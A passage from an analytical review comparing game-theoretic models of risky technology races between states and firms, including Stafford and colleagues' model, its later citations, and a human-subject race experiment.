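Of the recommendations, lowering enmity fits both models best. Armstrong and colleagues suggest trust-building and joint projects, and add that friendlier teams could agree to depart from the Nash equilibrium when it is especially dangerous, such as when capability matters little. Stafford and colleagues propose institutions that build trust, or a mix of rewards and penalties to dissuade both sides from deploying a particularly risky technology.

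The models differ on whether outsiders should help a laggard. In the 2016 model with public information, helping the laggard narrows the lead and can only make the race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues imagine a bitter rivalry between the United States and China in which one is ahead in autonomous weapons and the other is willing to take risks. They suggest the world might be safer if other countries helped the laggard catch up, so that it could compete without being reckless, or helped the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gave up.

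An outsider would need to know a lot to choose correctly. At the third chart's settings, helping the laggard catch up cuts the risk from 41% to 6.8% at an enmity of 0.95, but doubles the risk at an enmity of 0.18. Nobody can measure enmity on this scale. Stafford and colleagues warn against overgeneralizing from the results, and say that changing the gap may not be the best option even for third parties. They would use the model to identify dangerous moments in a race, and then consider every available policy.

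Both models give reasons for caution about secrecy. If spying gave two hostile states the same knowledge, they might take fewer risks than if one were behind. But leaked knowledge could also make a harmless laggard capable, and a state with a temporary lead might rush to use that lead. When advising on secrecy, Armstrong and colleagues don't consider that shared knowledge might itself make a laggard's technology safer.

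Only Stafford and colleagues offer advice to safety researchers. Major military powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, and a partial improvement in safety might persuade them to go ahead while substantial risks remain. Researchers might therefore wait to share their results until they can make a powerful weapon much safer. Stafford and colleagues stress that safety research on weapons isn't always harmful, and that it reduces the danger when hostile states would deploy the weapons anyway.

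They also suggest making less powerful versions safer, to draw states away from the most powerful ones. Modeling Cooperation likewise counts safety insights that don't carry over to higher performance among those that reduce risk. But the 2δ1 bound implies that this can backfire too. With enmity at 0.3 and low-tech performance at 0.5, tied states have a reason to implement partially only if the risk of doing so is below 7.5%. If full implementation is too dangerous to tempt them, cutting the risk of partial implementation from 8% to 5% would cause them to stop waiting safely and start a race with an overall disaster risk of 8.7%.

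## How later work has cited and tested the model

The longest discussion of Stafford's model in later work is in "Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races", which Robert Trager, one of the model's co-authors, wrote with Nicholas Emery-Xu and Andrew Park. The article appeared online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in November 2023 and in print in 2024. Unlike Stafford's draft, it has passed peer review.

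In their literature review, Emery-Xu and colleagues report Stafford's finding that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. They doubt that real rivals know as much about each other as Stafford's states do, so they start from the model in "Racing to the Precipice", which already allows for secrecy, and add luck.

### Luck and secrecy

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the 2016 model's score, but a higher score now only improves the chance of winning. If the two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

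exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where exp is the exponential function and m is what they call decisiveness. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57% chance of winning at m = 1, 86% at m = 6 and 99.8% at m = 20.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because the same cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this for races in which states know only their own capability, or not even that. For races with public information, they prove only that the risk is higher when decisiveness (m) is extremely large than when it is close to 0. In their simulations, the risk rises steeply with m, then falls slightly once m passes 20.

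Armstrong and colleagues found that public information could be more or less dangerous than private information, depending on enmity and the importance of capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that decisiveness matters too. When the importance of capability (µ) is 1.44 and enmity (η) is 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only if decisiveness (m) is above 6.

When capabilities are public, the main danger is a near tie. If luck plays a larger role, a small cut in safety gives a state less of an advantage in a near tie, so both states quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, the main danger comes from weak states, which change their behaviour less as the role of luck grows.

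The switch at m = 6 applies only to this pair of settings and may mark only a small difference. As m grows without limit, the 2016 formulas apply and, at these settings, give a disaster risk of about 49.5% under both public and private information, so the extra danger from openness almost disappears again in the most decisive races.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical cases. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". If the United States had known that it was far behind, it might have given up. But it could only guess at the Soviet Union's progress. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was well ahead, and the Americans built missiles faster. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.

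This case also resembles Stafford's capable but frustrated laggard, except that the United States wrongly believed it was behind, a mistake Stafford's states can't make. The case is weak evidence for either model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one case for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information, and because they describe a build-up of weapons here, not the deployment of a technology before it was safe.

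One of their extensions lets the loser's precautions affect the chance of disaster, which brings the model closer to Stafford's. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions, so it takes fewer. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows any capabilities, the formula for safety gives 55% of its previous value. A race in which both sides can cause a disaster is therefore more dangerous than the 2016 model implies, even before either side falls behind.

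### How accurate the citations are

Emery-Xu and colleagues leave out a condition when they summarize the gap result. In Stafford and colleagues' Proposition 2, high enmity makes a gap riskier than a tie only if the laggard's technology also works well enough. The omission is odd because Emery-Xu and colleagues' policy advice depends on a similar distinction. They suggest using disclosure to identify "incapable laggards" and then offering them technology or payments not to race.

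The summary also refers to a "larger gap", although the 2022 draft's main model has only one size of gap. It mentions investments in safety and research too, which states in the draft can't make. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the 2021 version, so revisions may explain some of these differences.

They also credit that version with the claim that a state may take more risk because it overestimates its rival. The 2022 model can't produce this result, because each state sees the other's knowledge level at the start of every period.

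Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, place the two models in one line of work that began with "Racing to the Precipice". They credit Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu's paper with studying what rivals know about each other, and Stafford's 2021 version and "The IAEA Solution" with studying the gap between rivals. This fairly describes the main difference in emphasis between the two models.

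In Jensen and colleagues' own model, developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Someone who controls the price, such as a government or a cloud provider, can subsidise a developer. If better performance makes safety much more expensive, a subsidy that brings two developers closer together tends to increase the risk, as a narrower lead does in the 2016 model. A smaller subsidy may do harm, but a very large subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the subsidiser wishes, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can take more care.

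Stafford and colleagues are more open than Jensen and colleagues to helping a laggard catch up. Both developers in Jensen and colleagues' main version can cause a disaster, so the disagreement is about more than whether laggards are dangerous. In their model, a weaker developer can always become safer by giving up performance. Stafford's laggard has no safer version to choose until it learns more, so it has more to gain from catching up.

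These two discussions share authors with each other and with Stafford's paper. Citations by other researchers are mostly brief. Fudenberg and Koh discuss Stafford's model in one sentence of "Cooperating against Catastrophe" and thank Allan Dafoe for conversations.

### An experiment with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han (July 2026), cites Stafford's paper among models of international technology races. The experiment provides some evidence on how people behave when they are behind, though it was not designed to test Stafford's model.

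Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved a player forward one and a half steps and earned more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, and tied players split it.

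Unsafe choices also increased the risk of a setback that would make the player lose everything earned in the race. A player who chose Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and one who chose it in half the rounds faced half that risk.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The data supported neither of the main hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players were no safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing the first results, did choose Unsafe more often.

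The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each additional step of a player's lead reduced the odds of that player choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). When the analysis left out the player's first-round choice, the coefficient was −0.238 (p = 0.113), too uncertain to rule out chance.

After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect reverses, and a bigger lead goes with more Unsafe play. Simpler regressions that combine all these situations show no tendency for leaders to play more safely. The rival's last move predicted a player's choice much better than the lead did, and the odds of an Unsafe move roughly doubled after the rival played Unsafe.

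This is weak support for Stafford's account of laggards, because only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. A player who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe without any risk, whereas a laggard in Stafford's model runs a greater risk than a leader using equally powerful technology. The risk was also private, so a setback harmed only the player who suffered it, but that difference might not matter much because Stafford's results also hold for private disasters.

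The participants were also individuals playing the role of companies, without the advisers, voters or military commitments that affect a government's decisions. Fernández Domingos and Han kept the prize constant, so they couldn't observe whether laggards become more reckless as losing becomes worse. A closer test of Proposition 2 would vary how bad losing is and make the unsafe option more dangerous for the player with less knowledge.

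### Ties and gaps in other recent models

Two modelling papers from 2026 cite "Racing to the Precipice" but not Stafford's paper in their reviews of earlier work, so they offer independent comparisons. In the first, by Roussel and colleagues, two states decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a win by racing has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe. A state that pauses slows down but can still win, and would do so safely. The model represents luck with the same kind of formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues use.

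Roussel and colleagues find that when two states are nearly tied, both race unless they consider a catastrophe very harmful. They also find a case they call "Subversion", in which a state that is well ahead pauses while the other races.

Their formulas can also show whether a tie or a lead is riskier. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a catastrophe −C. Enmity on the scale used by Armstrong and Stafford is then 1/(1 + C). The table gives the risk of catastrophe for a tie and for a lead of 0.3, calculated at σ = 0.1, one of the levels of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues chart.

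| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Equivalent enmity | Tie | Lead of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 15% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0 or 15% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0 or 15% | 0 |

Where the table gives two values, there are two equilibria, one in which both states pause and one in which both race. With a lead of 0.3, the leader always pauses. In the first two rows, the laggard races because this raises its chance of winning from about 5% to 18%.

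In Roussel's model, as in Stafford's, a laggard may therefore gamble while the leader holds back, and a gap can be riskier than a tie. In Stafford's Proposition 2, a gap becomes riskier when enmity is high. But in Roussel's model, it is riskier only in the middle row of the table, where enmity is low enough for tied states to pause together and high enough for a laggard to race. Even then, it is riskier only if the tied states trust each other to pause.

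The models differ here because catching up lowers the laggard's risk in Stafford's model, while in Roussel's, racing carries the same 15% risk for every winner. The lower risk matters most when enmity is so high that the laggard would have deployed a system anyway.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, reach a conclusion closer to that of *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and neither can restart. Each further advance by the leading firm risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once one firm has stopped, the other continues as long as the proportional increase in its profits exceeds the risk.

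In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm has more reason to continue when its rival is close. In their main example, firms compete for shares of a prize. A firm level with its rival holds half the prize and can still gain the other half, while a firm far ahead already has most of it. Fudenberg and Koh add that in several versions of the model, a firm with a level rival stops at close to the same point as a firm whose rival never started, so the effect may be modest. A laggard can't cause a disaster in this model, whereas that danger is central to Stafford's account.

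Fudenberg and Koh describe "The AGI Race and Existential Risk" (National Bureau of Economic Research, May 2026) as the static 2016 game with market structure added. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's result about dividing resources among more firms concerns the number of racers, not the distance between them.

"Cooperating against Catastrophe", which Fudenberg and Koh released two months after "Racing to Ruin", cites Stafford. In the equilibrium that allows restraint, the trailing firm races until it catches up. This does not directly add to the risk, which depends only on how far the leading firm is above the safety threshold.

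In one example, the leader starts at the safety threshold with a small lead. It can stay at the threshold, let the follower catch up, and then continue at a safe pace alongside it. But if the follower would keep racing after catching up, the leader gets a payoff of 0.3396 from slowing down and 0.3448 from racing from the start. As in Stafford's model, the leader's caution while ahead depends on what it expects to happen in a tie.

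In both of their papers, Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy can make restraint harder, because a firm that hides its progress can build a lead before its rival responds. This differs from the 2016 result that ignorance is safest, which comes from a race in which nobody can respond to anything. But in "Racing to Ruin", faster detection doesn't always help. If each firm suspects that the other might never stop, it may respond to faster detection by waiting for the other to stop first, and an agreement to stop early can collapse. Such an agreement becomes possible again only when detection is fast enough that a firm gains little by waiting.
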